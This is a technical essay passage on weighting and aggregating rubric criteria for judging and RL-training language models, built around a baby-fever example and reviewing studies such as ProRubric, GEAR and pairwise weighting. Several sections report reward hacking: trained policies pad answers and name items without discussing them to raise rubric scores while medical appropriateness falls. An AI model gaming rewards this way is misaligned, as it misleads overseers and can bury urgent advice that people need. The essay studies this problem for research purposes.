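The earlier training example used four replies to the parent. One met only criterion A (score 0.4), one met B to E (0.6), one met A and E (0.5), and one met B and D (0.3). The two that met A, by advising urgent care, average 0.45, and so do the two that didn't. Meeting A therefore doesn't predict a higher or lower score in this group.

Psychometricians have a measure for this, the *effective weight*:

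effective weight = covariance of the criterion's points with the total ÷ variance of the total

The criteria's effective weights add up to 1. Across these four replies, criteria A, B and D have an effective weight of 0, C has 0.6 and E has 0.4. The friendly close accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in scores and the urgent-care advice for none of it, because the replies that mention urgent care are also the ones that leave out nearly everything else.

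Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied the same problem in composite indicators, such as university league tables, which add up weighted indicators much as a rubric adds up criteria. They prefer to measure influence as the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if one indicator could be held fixed. When the criteria are independent, this comes to

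influence = w² × variance of the criterion ÷ sum of the same product over all criteria

If a share p of replies meet a yes-or-no criterion, the criterion has a variance of p × (1 − p). The variance is largest when half the replies meet the criterion and close to zero when nearly all or hardly any do.

| | Share of the points | Influence if half of replies meet each criterion | Influence if 95% of replies meet A |
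|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% | 23% |
| B | 20% | 15% | 31% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 31% |
| D | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| E | 10% | 4% | 8% |

Each criterion's influence shifts during training even though the weights stay fixed, so a designer can't set that influence once and expect it to last. Some of this shift is harmless, since a policy that nearly always gives the urgent-care advice has little left to learn about it.

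Overlap between criteria also affects how much each one counts. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, while publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts about three times as much as publications.

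The real league tables have the same problem. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent and recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10 per cent, but their influences were about 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. These influence figures can add up to more than 1 when indicators are correlated. In many of the six indices that Paruolo and colleagues analysed, the indicators' influence was very different from their stated importance, and often no set of non-negative weights would have made the two match.

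Some judges add a further distortion. Instead of a yes or a no, many training set-ups use the judge's confidence, measured as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion then enters the total with a coefficient of

weight × (average score when the criterion is met − average score when it is not)

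If that gap is 5 for urgent-care advice and 20 for a friendly close, perhaps because friendliness is easier to spot, the coefficients are 4 × 5 and 1 × 20, so the two criteria count equally. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal weights, a criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above the average would therefore count roughly two and a half times as much as one whose gap is one standard deviation below it.

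Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling every criterion so that all the gaps were the same, but the rankings got worse even though they had the correct labels. The share of response groups ranked correctly, meaning that a response that met more criteria always scored higher, fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. So unequal influence is sometimes useful, for instance when criteria that the judge can barely assess count for less.

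### The case for equal weights

All this might suggest that designers should take great care over the exact numbers. Psychologists reached nearly the opposite conclusion decades ago. They had been comparing experts with simple formulas at tasks such as predicting students' grades, where the formula multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, brought five such comparisons together. These are three of them, with the correlation between prediction and outcome:

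| What was predicted | Experts or other human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

For the random column, Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights for each study, random except for their signs, which were fixed. Even these did better than the human judges. Equal weights did better still, and in the two student studies they beat weights fitted to past cases by regression. Fitted weights were clearly better than equal weights only for the patients. Fitting requires many cases with known outcomes, at least 15 or 20 per variable, according to Dawes. Developers who use a rubric usually have no measured outcome, and this is one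 of the situations in which he recommends equal weights.

Dawes explains the result by a *flat maximum*, meaning that near the best weights, large changes in them make little difference to the predictions. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. On this view, an expert's contribution is to choose the variables and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. He repeats a rule from his earlier work, which is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

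Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculates the expected loss from using equal weights. Suppose each of k independent variables has a true coefficient between 0.25 and 0.75, with every value equally likely, and someone uses 0.5 for all of them. The expected loss is k/48 of the variance in the outcome, or about 8 per cent of what the true coefficients would explain. (Wainer prints k/96, but the variance of a uniform distribution on that interval is 1/48.) He notes that the same result holds for any interval of that width. This is an average, and the loss can be much larger when one criterion matters more than all the others together. With one coefficient of 0.5 and four of 0.1, for example, using 0.25 for all five loses about half of what the true coefficients would explain.

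For the argument to hold, more of each variable must go with a better outcome, and the variables should correlate positively with each other. Dawes and Wainer also put all the variables on a common scale, so that each has the same spread. Giving every yes-or-no criterion one point doesn't equalize their spread, because a criterion that 95 per cent of replies meet varies far less than one that half of them meet. The psychologists' recommendation is therefore closer to equal influence than to equal points.

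### What an optimiser does to the conditions

Ordinary replies probably meet the correlation condition fairly well. A careful writer tends to mention urgent care, explain the thermometer and get the fluids right, so a reply that is good on one criterion is often good on the others. For the two totals above, if r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r).

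| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

If the scores are normally distributed, the right-hand column also gives the fraction of the possible gain that a developer gets, on average, by selecting on 2X + Y when the goal is the highest X + 2Y. That fraction is zero when the correlation between X and Y is −0.8.

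Criteria become negatively correlated when they compete for something, such as space in the reply, and the optimiser has already made the easy gains. Suppose two qualities are under the earlier limit from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where their squares add up to at most 100. Below the limit, both can improve together, and the score will rise under almost any weights. At the limit, the score is highest when the two qualities are in the same ratio as their weights. Equal weights lead to 7.1 on each, and weights of 4 and 1 lead to 9.7 and 2.4. If the limit is a straight line instead of a curve, the slightest difference in weight leads the optimiser to put everything into one quality.

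An example Dawes uses to support equal weights also illustrates this. In the 1970s the Denver police were choosing a new bullet, and the people involved could not agree how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Two researchers suggested equal weights, and everyone accepted the resulting choice. Dawes points out in a footnote that only eight bullets were not inferior to some other bullet on both counts, so any weights would have picked one of those eight, but the weights still determined which one. A strong optimiser discards the plainly inferior candidates, which leaves the weights to decide among the rest.

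Optimisation can also turn a criterion that indicated better responses into one that indicates worse ones. For example, replies that name a likely cause of the fever may tend to be better as long as replies are short. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, responses that met more of the criteria for included content also contained more false claims. Once a criterion favours worse responses, no positive weight can correct for it.

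When a policy can meet every criterion at once, every set of positive weights has the same optimum, the reply that meets them all. The fever rubric is like that, since five short pieces of advice fit easily into one message. The weights then affect only what the policy learns first and which criteria it misses when it falls short. But policies do fall short, and even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy missed more than half of the weight on included content, so its reward depended heavily on which criteria it met.

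### Changing the weights to see what moves

A designer can check whether the weights matter for a given rubric. People who build composite indicators do this with a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they vary the weights, and often the indicators and the aggregation method, and record how the ranking changes. Paruolo and colleagues describe it as a stress test.

A simple check is to calculate how wrong the weights would have to be before two replies changed places. The reply with B to E scored 0.6, and the reply with A and E scored 0.5. Both meet E, so the order depends on whether B, C and D, worth 5 points together, outweigh A, worth 4. The order can reverse if each weight can be off by about 11 per cent. The reply with A alone needs errors of 20 per cent to overtake the reply with B to E. Some pairs never reverse, because one reply meets everything the other does and more. Best-of-four selection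 among these replies therefore depends on a difference that few designers could defend, since hardly anyone can say whether A deserves 4 points or 4.5.

The usual analysis draws many sets of weights at random. If every way of dividing the points among the five criteria is equally likely, criterion A receives more than half of them in one draw out of 16, on average. In the other 15, the reply without urgent-care advice beats the reply that contains only that advice. An analyst would call that ranking robust because the choice of weights hardly affects it, but most doctors would still think it was wrong. Stability under different weights can't show that a weighted sum of these criteria ranks the replies well.

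The analysis is also limited when the score is a target, because it reranks a fixed set of replies, and an optimiser would have produced different replies under each set of weights. Measuring that effect requires retraining the policy with other weights.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

Designers who want unequal weights can estimate them from data if they have enough expert verdicts. Otherwise, they can ask a person to give each criterion a number, or use a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. In Saaty's method, a person compares two criteria at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other. A calculation then turns the table of answers into weights.

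*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) revives the method for rubrics under the name Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting. A language model is given the prompt, the whole rubric and two of its criteria, and judges which one an answer should lose more credit for failing. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if both judgments agree. The comparisons don't measure how much more important a criterion is, so every accepted preference enters the table as the same fixed ratio, α, and a tie or a disagreement enters as 1.

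Suppose α is 2, and the model prefers A to B, B to E and A to E:

| | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| E | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The weights are the table's *principal eigenvector*, meaning the set of positive weights that comes back unchanged, apart from a common factor λ, when one multiplies the table by it. Here they are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and λ is 3.05. If the comparisons fitted together perfectly, λ would equal the number of criteria, which is 3. They don't quite fit, because if A counts twice as much as B and B twice as much as E, A should count four times as much as E. The consistency index measures the misfit:

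consistency index = (λ − K) ÷ (K − 1)

where K is the number of criteria. In this case it is only 0.03, and Yang and colleagues prove that a misfit of this harmless sort never changes the order of the weights. If the model had instead preferred E to A, the three preferences would form a circle. Then λ would be 3.5, the index 0.25 and all three weights equal. The program divides the index by its average for random tables of the same size. If the result exceeds a threshold, τ, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view, and the program keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

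The method collects the model's judgments of which criteria are more important, and α converts them into relative weights. If the model ranks A above each of the other four fever criteria and ranks those four equally, A gets α times the weight of each. A outweighs the four combined only if α is greater than 4, regardless of the model's views on fever in babies.

### Six benchmarks and a search engine

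To test the weights, Yang and colleagues used six collections of paired responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. A rubric score counts as correct if it is higher for the response marked as better, and a tie earns half credit. All the methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts from the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons between criteria.

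| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers directly | Less weight for overlapping criteria | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
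| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Setting weights by pairwise comparisons raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. Asking the same model for numbers directly changed accuracy by less than one point and lowered it on two benchmarks. The method in the fourth column uses no information about importance. It reduces the weights of criteria that tend to pass or fail together, and it achieved more than half of the average gain from pairwise comparisons. So a good part of the benefit may come from correcting the excess influence of overlapping criteria, as with the dean's indicators, and less from knowing which criteria matter most.

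Yang and colleagues chose α and τ separately for each benchmark and don't mention using separate data to do so, which could make their method look better than it is. This risk is probably small for α, because every value they tried from 2 upwards beat the overlap method on average across four benchmarks. In some cases, changing the judge affected scores more than changing the weights did. On JudgeBench, equal weights scored 0.589 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.802 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

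They then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on real user prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates against reference answers, corrected for length, were:

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |

The pairwise weights also beat equal weights on the other four measures for all three models, usually by 1 to 4 points. On AlpacaEval they at least doubled the gain from training. This effect is larger than the benchmark accuracies would lead one to expect, which is consistent with the idea that weights matter more when a rubric is used for training than when it is used for grading. However, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final answers, so a policy trained with those weights may have had an advantage. The overlap method, which doesn't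 use GPT-4.1's judgments of importance, also beat equal weights on AlpacaEval for all three models, but by only about 1 to 3 points. The paper reports no repeated runs.

Results from Yuanbao, Tencent's AI search engine, seem to suggest the opposite. *From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score sets of documents before a language model writes an answer from them. For each query, three language models write answers using web search, and a program extracts and merges criteria from those answers. A model then tailors the criteria to the documents the search engine found. On 2,000 pairs of document sets, Lu and colleagues measured how often the score agreed with a human verdict on which set was better, then removed one part of the rubric at a time.

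| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No document-specific criteria | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

Equal weights lowered performance by 0.3 points, or about six pairs out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. Leaving out the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5 points.

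The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A language model wrote Yuanbao's weights along with the criteria, which resembles the method that gained almost nothing in Yang and colleagues' own table. The Yuanbao result shows that these particular weights added little, but leaves open whether better ones would have helped. Yuanbao's procedure also removes duplicate criteria before assigning weights, so the weights may have had less overlap to correct. And a rubric with many specific criteria is already weighted to some extent, because important topics tend to produce more criteria.

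Dropping the negative criteria amounts to setting their weights to zero. Dawes's argument would predict this pattern, with a small loss from making the weights equal and a large one from ignoring variables that matter. Gunjal and colleagues' result also fits, since removing the importance labels from their rubrics didn't lower the score.

Lu and colleagues didn't train their system on an equally weighted rubric, so their comparison covers only grading. Most of the evidence that weights matter in training comes from Yang and colleagues' three small models. A designer with limited time would probably do better to look first for missing penalties and duplicate criteria, and then check whether the other criteria combined can outweigh the most important one. Better weights can't make up for a missing criterion, and in one medical training experiment, changing only the weights didn't stop reward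 hacking.

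## How the points are combined

Under the weighted sum, the fever reply with B to E (temperature, fluids, likely causes and a friendly close) beats the one with only A (urgent care). The aggregation rule determines whether other criteria can make up for a missing A, and the weights determine how many points that takes. A weighted sum lets other criteria make up for any missing one, which suits some tasks. For example, a literature review that leaves out one method but explains three others may be just as useful. It suits the fever reply less well, because advice about taking a temperature can't replace the advice to take the baby to hospital.

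### The same four replies under other rules

An *all-or-nothing group* adds the combined weight of several criteria to the score if a reply meets all of them, and nothing otherwise. A *gate* sets the whole score to 0 if a reply misses a chosen criterion. A *cap* instead limits the score to a set maximum, as DOGBENCH does for critical failures in software documentation. The table applies these rules to the four replies from the training example, with a cap of 0.3.

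| Criteria met | Weighted sum | Groups {A, B} and {C, D, E} | Gate on A | Cap without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, C, D, E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, E | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, D | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

With grouping, the A-only reply, which gives the urgent advice, still ranks below the B-to-E reply. It drops to 0 because it doesn't explain the thermometer, while the B-to-E reply keeps the 4 points of the other group. In GRPO, the B-to-E reply's advantage would rise from 1.34 to 1.73. No other grouping puts the A-only reply ahead. If A is in its own group, the A-only reply scores 0.4 and the B-to-E reply 0.6, as before, and if A shares a group with any other point, the A-only reply scores 0.

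A gate on A puts both replies with the urgent advice ahead of both replies without it. But if the judge is wrong about A, a good reply can score 0 or a reply without the advice can keep all its points. A gate can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If one reply in twenty mentions urgent care, 44 per cent of groups of 16 contain no such reply. Every reply in those groups scores 0, so the policy doesn't learn from them to explain the thermometer either. The cap has a milder form of this problem, since the two replies without A tie at 0.3 although one meets twice as many criteria.

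Designers can mix these rules. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, sorts criteria into dimensions and takes a weighted average of the dimension scores. Violating one non-negotiable criterion gives its whole dimension a penalty score, though the other dimensions can still partly offset the penalty.

A limit can also apply to each criterion separately. Fan and colleagues found that evening out a judge's confidence across criteria made rankings worse, and they clip it instead. Their program estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group of responses and moves any score outside that range to the nearer limit, so one extremely confident verdict can't outweigh several ordinary ones. Of the methods they compared, clipping ranked responses best. Rounding each score to yes or no did far worse, lowering the share of groups ranked correctly from 75.3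 to 31.4 per cent on one dataset, because it produces many ties. All-or-nothing groups leave even fewer distinct scores.

The table has no column for a holistic mark, or implicit aggregation, because the rubric alone doesn't determine it.

### What each criterion pays

An optimiser responds to how much the expected score rises when the policy meets a criterion more often. Suppose the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and W is the total weight. Under a weighted sum,

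expected score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) ÷ W

so each increase in pᵢ earns wᵢ ÷ W times that increase, however well the policy does on everything else. For an all-or-nothing group with combined weight w_G, and assuming that success on one criterion is independent of success on the others, the rate becomes

(w_G ÷ W) × the probabilities of all the other criteria in the group, multiplied together

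Take a policy that rarely gives the urgent advice but nearly always covers the thermometer and fluids:

| | Current probability | Weighted sum | Groups {A, B} and {C, D, E} | Gate on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A's rate of 0.40 means that raising the probability of meeting A from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.04 to the expected score. Grouping A with B raises A's rate because B is easy. If the policy met B only a tenth of the time, A's rate would be 0.06, well below its rate under the weighted sum. The gate gives A the highest rate and the rest a rate near zero until the policy has learned A.

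*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which derives the rates for sums and groups, adds that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Judging urgency correctly takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while a reminder to drink takes almost no effort. When a list has about thirty criteria and each carries a small share of the points, meeting the easy ones raises the score with the least effort. This argument describes the incentive but doesn't prove that training will follow it.

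### Higher coverage and worse answers

In the same paper, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, with a weighted sum as the reward, and scored the results on two parts of HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and cover, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

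Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the smaller runs, testing every 50 steps, and found that about 60 per cent of the fall had happened by step 50 of 300, so stopping early would have avoided only part of it.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy answered in 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion was that an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

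The researchers could see part of this incentive before training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, edited each one in a specific way and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
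| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

ProRubric is the researchers' own method. Under the weighted sum, an answer that loses its key advice but names one more item scores higher. Grouping removes the points gained by naming items. But none of the three rewards imposes a large penalty for deleting the key advice, which is what one would expect from the fever example. When a group already fails, missing one more of its criteria doesn't lower the score.

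Another edit added correct and relevant material that no criterion required. This raised the score by 22.7 points under the weighted sum and, judging by the ratios in the paper, by roughly 37 under ProRubric. Both rewards therefore encourage long answers.

### ProRubric and its controls

ProRubric sorts a list of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups called dimensions. A language model does the sorting and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a *failure clause*. This is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the answer on that dimension whatever else it contains. The judge passes or fails the answer on each dimension as a whole, and a pass earns the summed weight of the criteria in it.

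In the paper's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric reduces 32 criteria worth 233 points to four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). Points still add up across groups, so an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can earn 174 of 233 points, or 75 per cent.

The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time. All the trained models in this table are averages of three runs:

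| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Original criteria in ProRubric's groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
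| Original list, one holistic mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A holistic mark on the original list did as well as ProRubric, which is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' better results with holistic marking. Partial credit also did as well as strict grouping, so the researchers don't claim that a group has to be all-or-nothing. In their view, the common feature of the successful versions is that they never score a criterion alone and add it to the total. Removing the explicit failure clauses lowered ProRubric's score by 2.3 points.

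Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests slightly. But on a list of thirty otherwise equal criteria, a tripled one is still worth only three of the others, so the experiment doesn't rule out that heavier weights would help.

Shorter answers barely helped either, but they still averaged more than twice the untrained model's length, so length may have caused some of the fall. The holistic mark is better evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, because it produced answers that were nearly as long as the weighted sum's but scored almost 11 points higher.

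The strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, restored most of the appropriateness but lost two thirds of the gain in coverage. A penalty a quarter as strong left the weighted sum at 27.9 and brought ProRubric to 48.0, with coverage of 30.5. That is arguably the best compromise among the medical GRPO runs. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points under the strong penalty, but it led by 4.3.

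ProRubric still ends 17 points below the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's published answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, did much better, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Some of this advantage may come from the quality of the published answers. Fine-tuning also did more damage elsewhere, lowering the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, by 12 points.

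A language model produced all these scores. On HealthBench's physician-labelled cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 in balanced accuracy), but it did worse on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). GPT-5.6-luna, from another developer, also scored the weighted sum far below the untrained model (14.4 against 33.7). It scored ProRubric at 20.3, slightly below both the verbatim groups and the holistic mark. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 per cent.

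### Science, dialogue and writing

For the other domains, the researchers used four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. These are the changes from the untrained model:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
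| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, verbatim grouping and a holistic mark worked about as well as ProRubric. In science they recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria mattered there too. A science criterion might require the derivation of a threshold energy, and a policy can't satisfy it just by naming the threshold energy. Of 300 edits that named an item, 195 left the science reward unchanged. The researchers think science answers got worse because the policy added real but unneeded material.

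Whether the science answers got worse after training depends on the judge. When comparing them without a rubric, DeepSeek nearly always preferred the trained policy, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90 per cent of decided pairs. The researchers can't explain why writing improved. The science rubrics had only 7.5 criteria on average, some negative, while the other domains had 27 to 32 positive ones, so both the subject and the rubric's structure may have affected the results.

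Letting high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others can help when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the research literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

### Compensation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and blamed rubrics that say too little about faults. The ProRubric researchers blame aggregation. One of their experiments tests both explanations, although they present it only as a supplement. They added a criterion to every list, asking that the response answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness changed as follows:

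| | Original list | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Holistic mark | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion gained 8.2 points under the weighted sum, and switching to ProRubric without it gained 10.8. Doing both gained 17.1 but still left the policy 11 points below the untrained model, so each explanation seems to account for part of the fall. The comparison somewhat favours the missing-criteria account, because the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria and accounted for between a sixth and a third of the points. But the training judge applied the criterion badly. In a sample of its "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, DeepSeek rated 52 per cent as unwarranted.

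The aggregation account is also incomplete. When criteria are grouped, the judge gives one verdict on the whole group, so changing the aggregation also changes the judge's task. A judge that has to decide whether six requirements all hold may be stricter. Greater strictness could matter here, because a judge from the training judge's family credited about 45 per cent of the physicians' criteria on the trained policy's answers where DeepSeek didn't, up from 27.5 per cent before training.

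A cleaner experiment would collect one verdict per criterion from a strong judge and have a program combine the same verdicts as a weighted sum, in groups or with a gate. Each rule would need two training runs, one with the original criteria and one with added criteria that penalize specific faults, such as false claims and irrelevant material. Physicians would then compare the answers without a rubric. If compensation is the main cause, regrouping the original criteria should recover most of the loss. If missing criteria are the main cause, adding them should recover most of it even under a weighted sum. A run with criteria grouped at random would show whether the choice of groups matters.

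### Prerequisites and softer gates

Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. Credit for citing evidence should shrink when the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the reply gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, put such relations into a graph. Before training, a language model draws arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. Their method, GEAR, then adjusts the judge's verdict on each criterion, a number from 0 to 1:

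adjusted verdict = verdict × (q + (1 − q) × λ), with one bracket for each prerequisite

Here q is the prerequisite's adjusted verdict, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. GEAR sets λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply without it. The weighted sum then uses the adjusted verdicts.

If A were a strong prerequisite of the other four fever criteria, the reply with B to E would keep a fifth of its 6 points and score 0.12, while the A-only reply would still score 0.4. With λ at 1, the rule is the weighted sum, and with λ at 0 it behaves like a gate. If the judge were only half sure about A, the other criteria would keep 60 per cent of their points instead of losing them all. But an accurate graph might not contain these arrows, because GEAR is built to represent dependence rather than importance, and advice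 on thermometers makes sense without advice on urgent care.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule, three times each, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
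| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain weighted sum, probably because noisy verdicts on the prerequisites wiped out deserved credit. Where people had confirmed that the condition held, hard gates kept 23 per cent of the credit for the dependent criteria and GEAR kept 65 per cent. A graph with randomly rewired arrows also scored slightly below the weighted sum on the medical benchmark, so it matters which criteria the arrows connect. Writing each condition into the criterion's wording achieved about half of GEAR's gain and needs no new software.

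The medical benchmark here is HealthBench with its conversation-specific criteria. In the ProRubric study, this kind of score rose while appropriateness fell. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred GEAR's responses in 73 per cent of the decided cases, but they were judging how well the responses fitted the rubric. Lv and colleagues note that their method can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

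### Keeping the scores separate

A search can postpone the choice of an aggregation rule by using *Pareto selection*, which keeps every candidate that no other dominates. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Among the four fever replies, the one that meets A and E dominates the one that meets only A, and the one that meets B to E dominates the one that meets only B and D. The search keeps the two replies that aren't dominated, and doesn't have to decide how to weigh the urgent warning against points such as the thermometer.

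The prompt optimiser in *GEPA* selects in this way, but compares scores on different tasks instead of different criteria. It keeps the prompts that do best on at least one task, removes the dominated ones and picks one at random to rewrite next, favouring those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. The search tended to get stuck on one idea when it always rewrote the best prompt.

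According to GEPA's *candidate selection* documentation, users can also track each objective separately, which would allow one objective per criterion. Suppose four prompts had produced the four fever replies. One prompt would lead or tie on criteria B to E and another on A and E, so the search would choose the first as a parent two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, regardless of the weights. This would keep the urgent advice in the search, and a later rewrite might combine it with the rest.

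The search eventually has to produce one prompt, and GEPA returns the one with the highest average score. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) describes a version in which Pareto selection over several objectives chooses the parents, but a single score still decides whether the search accepts a new candidate. If that score is the weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can again make up for a low score on another at that step.

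With a long rubric, the search may also discard almost nothing. Five yes-or-no criteria allow at most ten replies with different score patterns to coexist without one dominating another, while twenty criteria allow up to 184,756. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* guide for AlphaEvolve recommends three to five measures for this reason, and warns that the search otherwise spends most of its time on candidates that lead on a trivial or noisy measure. A designer with twenty criteria would first need an aggregation rule to combine them into a handful of scores.

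## Fixed scores in automated search and self-improving agents

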